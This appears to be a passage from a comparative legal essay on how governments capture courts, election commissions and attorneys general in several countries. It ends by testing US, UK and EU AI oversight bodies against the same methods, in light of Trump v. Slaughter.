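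The law was due to take effect with the next Knesset, so the coalition that passed it could not be sure of benefiting. A coalition would also need at least one opposition vote to appoint a Supreme Court justice, which would give the opposition more power than Fidesz left its opponents. But one cooperative opposition member would be enough, and the politicians and the lawyers they chose would hold six of the nine votes, so they could appoint a justice without any judge's support.

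Eleven justices heard petitions against the law in June 2026 and questioned whether it gave politicians too much control, according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court raises concerns over biased judges after committee overhaul*. The Knesset's lawyers answered that greater public trust and a more diverse bench could justify lower professional standards among appointees, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset defends judicial appointments law in High Court filing*. The lawyers were unusually frank in conceding that merit would count for less. The gain in trust is speculative, since people who distrust judges chosen by other judges may be just as distrustful of judges chosen by party bargaining.

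Levin, meanwhile, could leave seats empty. As justice minister he convenes the committee, and for long periods he refused to convene it or to put Supreme Court seats to a vote. By late 2025 four of the court's 15 seats were vacant. In June 2026 a watchdog group asked the court to make Levin obey a judgment ordering him to convene the committee and select judges for all courts (Walla's *מבזה בשיטתיות את ביהמ"ש העליון* (2026)). The justices could order him to act, but as Versteeg notes, such rulings depend on whether the people they constrain comply.

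### The attorney general

Israel's attorney general advises the government, represents it in court and heads the public prosecution. The office's legal opinions bind ministers unless a court overturns them. Gali Baharav-Miara, the attorney general appointed by the previous government, repeatedly told Netanyahu's ministers that their plans were unlawful. Netanyahu was also on trial for corruption, so his cabinet had an interest in who ran the prosecution.

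Israel's cabinet could dismiss an attorney general only after a recommendation from a committee of justices, lawyers, academics and ministers (JNS, *Israeli High Court cancels government's decision to fire attorney general*). In June 2025 the cabinet dropped that requirement, and on 4 August it voted unanimously to dismiss the sitting attorney general. The Supreme Court froze the decision after a watchdog group and more than 15,000 citizens petitioned against it (University of Wisconsin Law School, *Israeli government votes to dismiss attorney general, escalating standoff with judiciary*). On 14 December seven justices unanimously annulled both the new procedure and the dismissal (The Jerusalem Post).

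Levin objected that no court in the world would impose on a government an attorney general it had no confidence in. In Israel the attorney general is both the government's legal adviser and a prosecutor. It is reasonable for a government to demand a legal adviser it has confidence in, but dangerous for it to demand the same of a prosecutor.

After failing to remove Baharav-Miara, the coalition passed a law in July 2026 to reduce her powers. The law, effective from January 2027, would let ministers disregard the attorney general's opinions and hire outside lawyers to represent the state. It would also give the coalition effective control over appointing and dismissing the attorney general, according to The Times of Israel's *Knesset advances bills repealing legislation weakening AG, politicizing judicial selection*.

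### After the October 2026 election

Netanyahu's bloc won 53 seats on 27 October 2026, against 48 for the Zionist opposition parties and 19 for two Arab-led lists. The Central Elections Committee, made up of party delegates and chaired by a Supreme Court justice, approved the result by 15 votes to two, with 14 abstentions, although coalition delegates demanded further investigation of suspected foreign interference (JNS's *Elections chief presents official results to Herzog amid foreign interference probe*). The chairman, Noam Sohlberg, who had voted to uphold the reasonableness amendment in 2024, said the lawful results bound everyone.

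Parties opposed to Netanyahu began repealing his laws before they had formed a government. In an overnight session ending on 1 December, they passed the first readings of bills to restore the old selection committee (60 votes to 43) and cancel the attorney general law (53 to 35). Each bill still needed two more readings. The selection law had taken effect when the new Knesset's term began. The attorney general law had not yet taken effect, so its repeal had to pass by the end of the month to keep the existing rules in force.

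Rothman called the process a farce and accused the new majority of rushing laws through without real debate. The majority had waived the usual 45-day wait, but the bills restore earlier rules and dismiss nobody, unlike Hungary's Seventeenth Amendment. Their weakness is that a later majority can reverse them just as easily. Roy Folkman, who chairs the committee that approved the faster procedure, said that a simple majority cannot amend Basic Laws (JNS's *Knesset begins reversing Netanyahu government’s judicial and media reforms*). The principle is sound, but his own side was amending a Basic Law with 60 votes out of 120.

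On 3 December Gadi Eisenkot, the former military chief who leads the anti-Netanyahu bloc, was preparing to swear in a government the following Monday, according to i24NEWS's *التطورات السياسية في إسرائيل لتشكيل حكومة 3.12.2026* (2026). If he fails, the president is expected to give Netanyahu a chance to form one. Politicians still take the court seriously. A rabbi representing ultra-Orthodox leaders left the coalition talks because he thought the court would strike down the proposed law on military conscription.

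### Germany: entrenching the court's rules

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, provided that the Bundestag, the lower house, and the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, each elect half the judges of the Federal Constitutional Court. It left most rules on the court, including the number of judges and the length of their terms, to an ordinary statute. Parliament had already cut the court from 24 judges in 1951 to 16 by 1963. A simple majority in the Bundestag could have cut it again with worse motives, or added a third panel of loyal judges.

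Supporters of an amendment to the Basic Law pointed to Poland and Hungary, and to the rise of the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD). On 19 December 2024 the Bundestag voted for it by 600 to 69, and the Bundesrat agreed the next day. The governing coalition had already collapsed, and in the election two months later the Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Greens won 413 of 630 seats, seven short of the 420 needed to amend the Basic Law. By the spring they would have needed votes from the AfD or the Left party to pass the amendment.

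| Control point | Now in the Basic Law | Still outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Each chamber elects half the judges; a statute may let the other chamber step in after a deadlock | The two-thirds majority; the federal president's formal act of appointment |
| Removal | Judges' terms, which a simple majority can no longer cut short | The rule that two thirds of the court must agree before a judge can be dismissed |
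| Size and terms | 16 judges in two panels of eight; 12 years, retirement at 68, no re-election | Nothing of importance |
| Money and procedure | The court's power to adopt its own rules of procedure | The budget; the votes needed to annul a law |
| Whether others obey | Rulings bind all courts and public authorities | Whether officials comply in practice |

The amendment would have blocked Hungary's 2011 expansion of its court and any early retirement rule for constitutional judges, unless the government had two thirds in both chambers. Parliament could still pass much of Poland's December 2015 statute on quorums and voting, at least on paper, and a president could still refuse to appoint the judges that parliament elects. The court could annul such measures, but a government might ignore the ruling, as Poland's did.

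The most important omission is the two-thirds rule for electing judges, which remains in the statute. A government with a simple majority in the Bundestag could therefore lower the threshold and fill the Bundestag's eight seats on the court alone as they fell vacant. Its appointees would then hold four of the eight seats on each panel, enough to stop the court from striking down laws, because a panel that splits four to four cannot find a law unconstitutional.

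Putting the rule in the Basic Law would have carried the opposite risk, because a party with just over a third of the Bundestag could then have blocked every election, and the majority could not have changed the threshold without that party's votes. The drafters instead chose a fallback for seats that stay vacant. The court proposes candidates, and if the responsible chamber still elects nobody within three months, the other chamber may fill the seat. The other chamber also needs a two-thirds majority, but only state governments vote in the Bundesrat, and blocking an election there takes 24 of its 69 votes. A party that is strong in the Bundestag but sits in few state governments could not block one.

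The first serious deadlock after the reform came from inside the government. On 11 July 2025 the Bundestag was due to elect three judges. The Christian Democrats' leaders had agreed to support Frauke Brosius-Gersdorf, a law professor nominated by their Social Democratic partners, but many of their MPs refused, mainly because of her views on abortion. A late allegation of plagiarism, which she rejected, gave them another reason to postpone. The Bundestag took all three elections off the agenda. She withdrew in August, and on 25 September the Bundestag elected another Social Democratic nominee, Sigrid Emmenegger, and the two other candidates.

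The delay was embarrassing but did little damage, because outgoing judges stay in office until their successors arrive. The December amendment also put that rule in the Basic Law. Tunisia had no sitting judges who could stay on when its parliament failed to agree. But the German rule can also reward obstruction, since a party that likes an outgoing judge can keep that judge longer by blocking a replacement. Hungary's rule on its prosecutor general had the same weakness.

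## What the cases share, where they differ and which safeguards slowed capture

Germany tightened its rules before anyone attacked them, so nobody knows yet how well they would hold. In seven other countries, a president or governing party tested the rules. The fourth column below shows the time from the first move against a guardian body to the date when the government's side could decide the cases it cared about.

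| Country | Control points used | Majority available | First move to control | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | Removal, size, appointment | 124 of 131 seats in the 1999 constituent assembly; an ordinary majority in 2004 | Four months in 1999; partly lost in 2002, regained with the 2004 enlargement | The same party holds the Assembly, which will elect all 32 judges |
| Hungary | Appointment, size and terms, procedure, removal | Two thirds (263 of 386) | 34 months (June 2010 to April 2013) | Fidesz out of power; five constitutional judges removed; Tisza can fill seats alone |
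| Poland | All five | Ordinary majority (235 of 460) and a friendly president | 13 months (November 2015 to December 2016) | Eight judges elected in 2026 run the Tribunal; the president disputes five of them |
| El Salvador | Removal, appointment | Two thirds (56 of 84, or 64 with allies) | One evening (1 May 2021) | Court captured; presidents may stand again without limit |
| Tunisia | Removal, appointment, procedure, disobedience | None; the president ruled by decree | Nine months for the election commission (July 2021 to April 2022) | Saied in his second term, which he won under his own commission |
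| Colombia | Appointment, within the rules | Allies controlled Congress | Never | Ban on re-election, restored in 2015 |
| Israel | Appointment, procedure, removal | Ordinary majority (64 of 120), enough to change most Basic Laws | Never, in almost four years | A new majority is repealing the changes |

Fidesz's two-thirds majority in parliament let it rewrite any rule and make its takeover look lawful, but it took longer than the other four governments that succeeded. It left the sitting constitutional judges in place, added seats and waited for others to fall vacant. Law and Justice had far fewer votes but finished in well under half the time, because it kept judges who had already been elected off the bench and left rulings unpublished. New Ideas dismissed El Salvador's constitutional judges. Five takeovers are too few to support a general rule, but in these five the willingness to break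 rules explains the speed better than the size of the majority does.

### Counting seats

Staggered terms slow down a government that obeys the rules. If a court has *n* seats, terms last *T* years and vacancies come at even intervals, then *n*/*T* seats open each year. A government that starts with no judges of its own and needs *m* seats for a majority waits *m* × *T*/*n* years. On a 15-seat court, filling a majority of eight takes 4.8 years with nine-year terms and 6.4 years with twelve-year terms. Fidesz therefore added about a year and a half to the next governing party's wait when it lengthened Hungarian constitutional judges' terms from nine years to twelve.

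If seats fall vacant at even intervals and the government fills each one, it gains a majority after slightly more than half a judge's term. On a 15-seat court with terms longer than seven and a half years, a government elected for four years therefore has to win again before it controls the bench. *“Good” Court-Packing?* (Daly, 2022) describes 18-year terms for the nine US justices as an idea with support in both American parties. Such terms would extend the wait to ten years.

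In practice, vacancies are seldom spread so evenly. In Poland five terms ended within about a month in 2015, as many as would have ended in three years if terms had been evenly staggered. In El Salvador four of the Chamber's five judges were elected in a single vote in 2018. When all of a court's long terms end together, whoever is in office that year can fill every seat, while those in office between these years fill none.

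Adding seats lets a government win a majority without waiting for vacancies. Suppose *s* of the *n* sitting judges are friendly to the government and it adds *k* loyal ones. It then has *s* + *k* of the *n* + *k* votes, which is a majority when *s* + *k* is greater than half of *n* + *k*, or *k* > *n* − 2*s*.

| Court | Seats before (*n*) | Seats added (*k*) | Friendly judges needed beforehand | Resulting majority |
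|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela, 2004 | 20 | 12 | 5 | 17 of 32 |
| Hungary, 2011 | 11 | 4 | 4 | 8 of 15 |
| Argentina, 1990 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 of 9 |
| United States, 1937 (failed) | 9 | up to 6 | 2 | 8 of 15 |
| Arizona, 2016 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 of 7 |
| Georgia, 2016 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 5 of 9 |

The last two rows cover American states where, as Versteeg recounts, Republican legislatures enlarged the highest court by ordinary statute. The legislatures cited a growing caseload, and Democrats accused them of packing the court.

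Hugo Chávez added more judges than he needed for a bare majority. If nine of the twenty judges had already been on his side, three new ones would have been enough. But some of the judges who had supported him had just turned against him after his quarrel with Luis Miquilena, and extra loyal judges protect a government against further defections.

The formula helps to explain why Hungary's governing alliance did not gain a majority on the constitutional court as soon as the court grew from eleven seats to fifteen. Judges the alliance had elected without other parties' support then held six seats, made up of the four new ones and two of the original eleven. They needed four of the original eleven for a majority of eight, which they reached in April 2013 after other seats fell vacant.

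### What the cross-country studies find

Constitutional lawyers distinguish judicial independence on paper (*de jure*) from independence in practice (*de facto*). Studies had disagreed about whether the first produces the second, with some finding no relationship and others a close one. In *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?*, Melton and Ginsburg re-examined the question with more data and the idea that protections work in combination and may have no effect alone. They found that only the rules on selecting and removing judges made courts more independent in practice, and that these two kinds of rule reinforce each other.

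El Salvador had a demanding selection rule, but its removal clause listed no grounds for dismissal. Once the Assembly had treated that clause as permission to dismiss anyone, it ignored the selection rule as well. In Poland the judges were hard to remove, but an absolute majority could choose them, and the dispute was over who had been chosen. Colombia's Senate could not pick judges freely because two other courts drew up six of the nine candidate lists, and Álvaro Uribe did not try to dismiss anyone.

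Melton and Ginsburg also found the effect strongest in authoritarian regimes and in countries with other checks on the executive. The result for authoritarian regimes is surprising. Perhaps written rules add less in settled democracies because custom already protects judges there. Like any comparison of this kind, theirs cannot easily rule out that the rulers who agree to write such rules down are the ones who already intended to leave judges alone.

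*The Global Assault on the Judiciary* (Haggard and Tiede, 2024), which examined 98 countries over 31 years, finds that attacks on courts have become more common. They are more likely under populist leaders, on the left or the right, and where the legislature, prosecutors, ombudsmen or auditors can no longer hold the executive to account. The summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size. It also can't show which came first, because the data would look the same if a government set out to weaken every check at once or if it could attack the court only because parliament had stopped resisting.

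American states offer a longer record of court packing. Zschirnt (2024), in *Packing State Supreme Courts*, collected every change in the size of a state supreme court since 1789. Expansion was more likely where the parties competed little and where the rules for choosing and retaining judges gave them less independence. Versteeg reports that Zschirnt found the Arizona and Georgia expansions out of line with that pattern. She also cites William Raftery's count of only five successful attempts to change the number of judges between 1980 and 2013, along with several failures. Arizona's expansion took three attempts, in 2011, 2015 and 2016, and according to press coverage she cites, the judiciary was to get money only if the court grew.

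The best-known figures on election commissions come from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project at the University of Gothenburg that bases its scores on the judgements of more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) found that the quality of elections was worsening in 22 countries in 2025 and improving in seven. In 2005 it was worsening in 11 and improving in 31. Latinoamerica21's *Voting is no longer enough*, which summarises a global democracy report, states that election commissions have lost a statistically significant degree of independence from the executive in 25 countries, and that governments intimidate people during elections in 21.

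Experts who think an election was unfair may lower their rating of the commission that ran it without separate evidence about its members. Expert ratings can also lag. The V-Dem Institute updates election-specific indicators only in years with a national election, so a mid-term takeover of a commission may not affect those scores until the next vote. Control of Tunisia's commission changed in April 2022, and the commission disqualified Saied's rivals in 2024.

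### Packing that leaves democracy standing

Carlos Menem in Argentina and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela both packed their countries' supreme courts by adding seats. Garcia Holgado and Sánchez Urribarri distinguish the two by purpose, classing Menem's packing as policy-driven and Chávez's as regime-driven. A court loses its independence in either case, but they argue that only regime-driven packing is a step towards ending democracy. Argentina remained a democracy without significant deterioration.

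They also drop Kosař and Šipulová's requirement that packing be irregular. Between 1947 and 2003, an informal norm in Argentina let an incoming president remake the Supreme Court, and Menem asked a journalist why he should be the only president in fifty years without his own court. If packing had become the custom, they reason, a test of irregularity would miss the most famous Argentine example. For Kosař and Šipulová, packing departs from the constitution however many presidents have done it. Both pairs of scholars count Menem as a packer, so the disagreement matters little in his case. It matters more for a country on its second or third round of packing, where politicians will claim that everyone does it.

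Garcia Holgado and Sánchez Urribarri are right that court packing does not always end democracy, because at least one democracy has survived it. It is less clear whether anyone can tell packing that will end democracy from packing that won't in time to act. The two scholars look for evidence of a leader's aims in the period when he plans the packing and in the act itself. They exclude the new judges' later rulings to avoid inferring the motive from the result.

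Hungary and El Salvador are hard cases for this method. In late 2010, Fidesz's open quarrel with the Constitutional Court was over a tax on severance pay, a clear policy dispute. New Ideas justified dismissing judges in May 2021 by citing their pandemic rulings, and four months later the replacements allowed Bukele to seek re-election. Someone judging by the stated reasons alone could have called both cases policy-driven. The scholars acknowledge that a leader may have several goals at once, which makes the label even harder to apply.

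Survival is also a low standard. Argentina's government packed the Supreme Court after elections returned in 1983. Daly considers this first packing a justifiable remedy, because the court dated from the authoritarian era and the government had no other way to reform it. But later presidents abused the precedent, and the repeated packing damaged the court and distorted its case law. Turkey's overhaul of its Constitutional Court in the 2010s also had a respectable democratic argument behind it, but Daly thinks the political context and the government's methods cancelled any benefit.

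Daly proposes judging a packing plan by its democratic context, its sponsors' stated purpose, their alternatives, the openness of the process and the risk that opponents will do the same. In *Court-Packing and Democratic Context*, a reply on the IACL-AIDC Blog, a critic observed that all of Daly's "good" examples come from transitions away from authoritarian rule and none from a working democracy. The critic also doubted that a party trying to stop an authoritarian rival could ever get that rival's agreement, which is a fair objection to any test that rewards cross-party consent. According to *Court-Unpacking*, which examines what to do with packed courts once the packers have lost power, most packing plans erode judicial independence, and even those with a credible cause often go wrong over time.

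A leader's other plans are a better warning than his stated reason for packing the court. Menem's milder purpose gets the credit for limiting the damage in Argentina, but the country's clearly worded term limit may deserve part of it.

### One body after another

In four of the five successful takeovers, the government used one captured body to gain or keep control of another. Venezuela's Constitutional Chamber appointed the electoral council when the Assembly could not agree. El Salvador's electoral tribunal accepted the new judges' order on re-election within about twelve hours. In Poland, the captured Tribunal upheld the new method for electing the council that proposes candidates for judgeships. In Tunisia, Saied's new judicial council nominated three members of his new election commission.

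Guardian bodies appoint, review and discipline one another. This protects them while they are all independent, but if one loses its independence, the damage spreads to the others. The same risk arises when another body steps in to fill a post that parliament has failed to fill. Germany turns to the other chamber of parliament, which a governing party is unlikely to control alone. Venezuela turned to judges who already sided with the president. If the governing party controls the fallback, it benefits from refusing to compromise.

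Disputed seats also gave governments an excuse. Civic Platform's premature election of two judges gave Law and Justice a grievance, which it used to justify replacing five. Tunisia's parliament missed its deadline for setting up the constitutional court, and Saied cited the delay as a reason not to have one. The American argument over packing the Supreme Court draws on a similar grievance. Senate Republicans refused to consider Merrick Garland, Barack Obama's nominee, in 2016, but in October 2020 they confirmed Amy Coney Barrett by 52 votes to 48, five and a half weeks after Ruth Bader Ginsburg's death. Daly reports that scholars such as Jan-Werner Müller concluded that Democrats would have to respond in kind.

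As the Polish case showed, a real grievance does not justify whatever follows it, but it gives a government's supporters something true to say and divides people who would otherwise defend the court together. Rules that fix the date of each judge's election and name the parliament entitled to hold it are mundane and easy to adopt. Poland lacked a clear rule of this kind until the Tribunal supplied one in December 2015, after both sides had already elected judges.

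International courts have ruled against the governments of Hungary, Poland and Venezuela, usually with good reasons but too late. András Baka received money but not his post, Mariusz Muszyński stayed on the bench after Xero Flor won its case, and the ban on Leopoldo López stayed in force. These courts address their orders to the state that carried out the removal, and by then someone else holds the job.

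Israel's attorney general, Gali Baharav-Miara, kept her post because a domestic court froze her dismissal before it took effect, so the government would have had to defy a court order to replace her. Quick rulings alone are not enough, since El Salvador's judges annulled their own dismissal the same evening and the police still kept them out. But officials can obey an immediate suspension by leaving things as they are, whereas obeying a judgment that comes four years later means removing someone from office.

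### Rules or election results

Versteeg concludes from the comparative literature that a court can do little to stop a majority determined to curb it. If so, the text of a constitution may matter much less than who wins the elections. The best evidence for this view is Hungary, where the coalition that won two thirds of parliament in 1994 limited its own power, while Fidesz did the opposite with a similar majority under essentially the same constitution.

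One explanation, which Versteeg summarises, is Tom Ginsburg's theory of political insurance. In this theory, politicians respect an independent court because they expect to lose office one day and will then want its protection. A party that sees no defeat coming lacks that reason to respect the court. Zschirnt's finding that uncompetitive states expand their courts more often fits this explanation, as does the behaviour of Bukele, who had little reason to fear losing an election.

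Voters did not reliably punish the attacks either. Law and Justice won 37 percent of the vote in 2015 and reached 47 percent in some later polls, a rise that Versteeg attributes mostly to a booming economy and new welfare programmes. In a survey experiment across several countries, Engst and Gschwend found that citizens' commitment to an independent judiciary weakens as politics becomes more polarised and trust in courts falls.

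Versteeg thinks judges can affect this in advance by ruling for different groups over time, which builds goodwill. South Africa's Constitutional Court did so when it struck down both apartheid statutes and laws passed by the African National Congress. The advice is sensible but has limits. Hungary's Court annulled about a third of the legislation it reviewed between 1990 and 1995, under governments that tolerated this, but the authority it built up did not deter Fidesz. Judges who avoid every clash to stay popular also give a government part of what it would have gained by packing the court.

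Rules and elections can't be fully separated, because rules determine how votes become seats. Fidesz's alliance won two thirds of the seats in 2014 with less than half the vote, and Poland's Law and Justice won a majority of the Sejm with 37 percent. Under a more proportional system, both parties would have had to bargain with other parties for votes, as Fidesz did over Constitutional Court seats in 2016. The two-thirds rule worked then against the same government that had overcome it in 2010.

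Colombia comes closest to a case where rules restrained a popular president with a friendly congress. Uribe's allies in the Senate had elected every judge, but the court ruled against him. Politics also contributed, because his coalition had other candidates ready and his allies could accept the ruling and keep power, whereas New Ideas depended on Bukele himself. Comparing two presidents cannot show how much each factor mattered.

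Israel's case suggests that political resistance mattered more than written protections, because its protections were among the weakest and its court lasted longest against a hostile government. Reservists and trade unions stopped the first judicial selection bill. Poland's recovery supports a similar conclusion, since the V-Dem Institute listed it among the democratising countries in 2025, when Law and Justice's appointees still ran the Constitutional Tribunal.

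But appointment rules affect how long a government must keep winning elections before it controls a court. If Hungary's eleven seats had opened at even intervals under the old nine-year terms, and Fidesz had left the Court's size alone, it would have filled five by February 2015. It lost its two-thirds majority in a by-election that month, so it would have needed opposition votes to fill the sixth. Fidesz would probably still have gained a majority on the Court after regaining two thirds in 2018, and while it held two thirds it could have changed the number of seats at any time. In Poland, the constitution fixed the number of seats and Law and Justice could not amend it. Evenly spaced appointments there would have given the party a lawful majority in 2020, during its second term.

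No appointment rule prevents capture by a party that keeps winning elections for eight years, let alone sixteen. Delay helps most against a government that is about to lose power. The Netanyahu coalition's judicial selection law applied only from the next Knesset, and the coalition lost the October 2026 election.

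## Government AI oversight bodies tested against the same methods

In 2023, governments began setting up bodies to examine advanced AI models. None of these bodies is established in a constitution, and the American and British ones began without a statute, so a government could take control of them without a two-thirds majority or a disputed oath. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that Congress may not shield the heads of most regulatory agencies from dismissal, which limits how independent any future federal AI commission could be.

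### Trump v. Slaughter

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair competition and deceptive business practices, had several of the standard protections. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), the president appoints its five commissioners with the Senate's consent for staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. The president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". If the terms were evenly spaced, a president who started with no allies on the commission would wait 4.2 years for a majority of three.

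In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission had three Democrats and two Republicans. Donald Trump named a new chair, and the old one, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later, as departing chairs customarily do. Once the Senate confirmed a Republican to replace her, his party would have held three of the five seats. In March Trump nevertheless dismissed the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying that keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He didn't need their votes, but they could have voted against the majority and published their reasons. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), he also fired Democratic members of agencies that protect people from discrimination at work and from unsafe products.

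Slaughter sued, and a district court ordered her reinstatement. The Supreme Court suspended that order while it considered the case, then ruled against her on 29 June 2026 by six votes to three.

Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) starts from Article II of the Constitution, which vests "the executive Power" in one president and makes him responsible for seeing that the laws are faithfully executed. The president cannot do this alone, so Congress gives him officers. Roberts reasons that these officers use the president's power and so must answer to him. If the president could not dismiss them, voters would not know whom to blame for what they did.

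The Constitution does not mention removal, so both sides argued from history. In 1789 the First Congress debated who could dismiss the head of the new foreign affairs department. The House deleted a clause making him "removable by the President", because it might suggest that Congress was granting a power the president already had. Roberts takes this as proof that the Constitution gives the president that power. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, replies that the House settled only whether the president could remove officers, and left open whether Congress could set limits. Roberts argues that settling the first question also settles the second, since Congress cannot limit a power the Constitution gives the president, such as the power to pardon.

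Slaughter's best precedent was *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case in which a unanimous court upheld the same protection for the same agency. The justices reasoned that the FTC had no executive power, only "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" functions. That reasoning was easy for Roberts to attack, because the FTC writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies in federal court, and the Supreme Court had since classed all of this work as executive. Slaughter did not claim that the agency exercises no executive power today. The majority overruled whatever remained of the precedent.

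Sotomayor relies more on practice. Congress had created dozens of agencies on this model over more than a century, and more than a dozen presidents had accepted them. Presidents could also influence the agencies in other ways, since they usually name the chair and shape the budget, and the FTC's priorities had shifted between administrations.

Sotomayor's most useful point for institutional design is that the other protections depend on the limits on removal. A president who can dismiss anyone can get round a rule on party balance by firing every commissioner from the other party. He can also end a seven-year term in its first month, or dismiss all but one member of a commission. El Salvador's staggered judicial terms also failed once the Assembly could dismiss judges without a stated cause. That experience supports Sotomayor's view of the ruling's consequences, though it cannot settle what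 Article II means.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with Roberts but worried about the consequences. Congress had let these agencies make law and judge disputes, perhaps because it believed they would be independent, and the president now controls those powers. Gorsuch wrote that a company out of favour with the White House might survive an investigation by one agency, but not a hostile rule from a second and an in-house prosecution by a third.

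### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the justices ruled 5–4 that Lisa Cook could stay on the board of the Federal Reserve. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026) explains that the board's seven members serve staggered 14-year terms and that the president may remove them only "for cause". If seats opened only as terms expired, one every two years, a president who began with no allies on the board would need eight years, or two full presidential terms, to appoint a majority of four.

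Trump had announced Cook's dismissal on social media in August 2025, this time citing a cause, another official's accusation of mortgage fraud. The majority held that he should first have told her of the charge and heard her answer. The justices did not decide whether the accusation was true, because the facts "have yet to be found" (Roberts, quoted in News From The States). They also declined to define what counts as cause. Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* concludes that Trump could try again.

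The majority treated the Federal Reserve as a special case because it follows in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which influenced monetary policy without being fully under the president's control. Sotomayor asked why only monetary policy deserves this treatment, and what happens when Congress gives the Federal Reserve tasks that those banks never had. The Federal Reserve can now seek penalties of up to a million dollars a day, for instance. No early American institution resembles an AI regulator, so an AI commission could hardly claim the same exception.

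Cook also kept her job because a court acted early. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*, a district court ordered that she remain in her post during the lawsuit, and the appeals court left that order in place. Slaughter won a similar order, but the Supreme Court suspended it. Obeying the order in Cook's case meant leaving things as they were, as it did with Israel's attorney general.

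### What Congress could still build

Suppose Congress created an AI commission that could write binding rules, fine developers and take them to court. Under *Slaughter*, the president could dismiss its members at will, even if the statute limited removal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) highlights the majority's test, under which an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties.

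If Congress included for-cause protection anyway, courts would probably strike out that clause and keep the rest of the statute, as the Supreme Court has done before. Ordinary litigation would then give the president control of an American AI commission with all its powers intact. Landau and Dixon warned that capturing a strong court may do more harm than weakening it. Congress could guard against this outcome with a clause under which the commission's powers lapse if courts strike down the protection. But that clause would give a president who disliked AI regulation a reason to challenge the protection.

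The Congressional Research Service lists several other tools that remain. Congress can require the Senate's consent for each appointment, set procedures that an agency must follow before it acts, take back powers it has delegated, and require a quorum or a supermajority vote.

If a five-member AI commission needed four votes for any order and three members came from the president's party, the president's side would need one opponent's vote to punish a company. If the president dismissed both opponents, the remaining three members could issue no orders. Poland's 2015 quorum rule would have paralysed its Constitutional Tribunal in the same way. The four-vote rule would therefore stop a president from using the commission as a weapon, but would help one who wanted no enforcement. If orders instead needed two thirds of the members in office, the three loyal members could issue them alone after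 the dismissals.

The expert staff of such a commission might not be safe from dismissal either. Jones Day (2026) notes that the ruling does not directly cover civil servants or officers below the top rank, but could support arguments that the president may remove them too. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the language was broad enough to give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. If the courts go that far, a president could dismiss an engineer for reporting that a model failed a test.

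Roberts still allowed Congress to create independent bodies to help with its own work, citing a 1976 case that distinguished the power to sue from powers to investigate and inform, which can serve the legislature. The Government Accountability Office, the federal audit office, already works like this. The president appoints its head, the comptroller general, for a single 15-year term after a commission of congressional leaders recommends names, and only Congress can begin a removal. An AI inspectorate on this model could examine frontier models and publish what it found, but it would have to rely on others to act.

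Congress can give a federal AI body independence from the president or enforcement powers, but probably not both. Article II binds only the federal government, so a state could still protect its own AI regulator from dismissal if the state constitution allowed it.

### The American bodies

The heads of the three main AI bodies have no fixed terms in law. The table compares these bodies with the FTC and the Federal Reserve.

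| Body | Legal basis | Who appoints its leaders | Who can remove them | Who pays | Who must obey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US) | Decisions of the Commerce Department | The department | The department | Congress, through the department's budget | Nobody; developers cooperate voluntarily |
| AI Office (EU) | A Commission decision of January 2024 and the AI Act | The European Commission | The European Commission | The EU budget | Providers of general-purpose AI models |
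| AI Security Institute (UK) | A ministerial decision of 2023 | The ministry | The ministry | The ministry's budget | Nobody; developers cooperate voluntarily |
| FTC | Statute of 1914 | The president and the Senate | The president, at will since June 2026 | Congress | Companies under its rules |
| Federal Reserve Board | Statute | The president and the Senate | The president, for cause and after a hearing | The bank's own income | Banks it supervises |

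The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023, under President Joe Biden, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It tested models from companies that agreed to give it access. On 3 June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Center kept the job of testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also became the industry's main contact in government and took on the task of opposing foreign rules that burden American companies.

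The institute belonged to the government and existed to examine companies, so a new government changing its priorities was not capture in the sense used for courts. Supporters could fairly say that voters had chosen a president who wanted less regulation. But the change came less than five months after his inauguration and needed no vote in Congress, whereas Law and Justice needed 13 months and a series of statutes to gain control of Poland's Tribunal. A later president could make the Center stricter, or close it, just as easily. The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October 2026, also depends on the president who created it.

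Inspectors general more closely resemble the audit offices in the country cases. They work inside federal departments, investigate waste and abuse, and report to both the department's head and Congress. If an official quietly dropped a safety test to please a developer, the department's inspector general would be the obvious person to uncover it. The president can dismiss inspectors general, but since 2022 the law has required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal.

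Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night in January 2025 without giving Congress the required 30 days' notice. Eight sued, and in September 2025 a federal judge found that he had broken the law. She did not reinstate them, reasoning that he could give the notice and dismiss them again after 30 days. A notice rule has some value because it makes a president explain himself, but it protects an inspector only if members of Congress object to his reasons.

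### The European Union's AI Office

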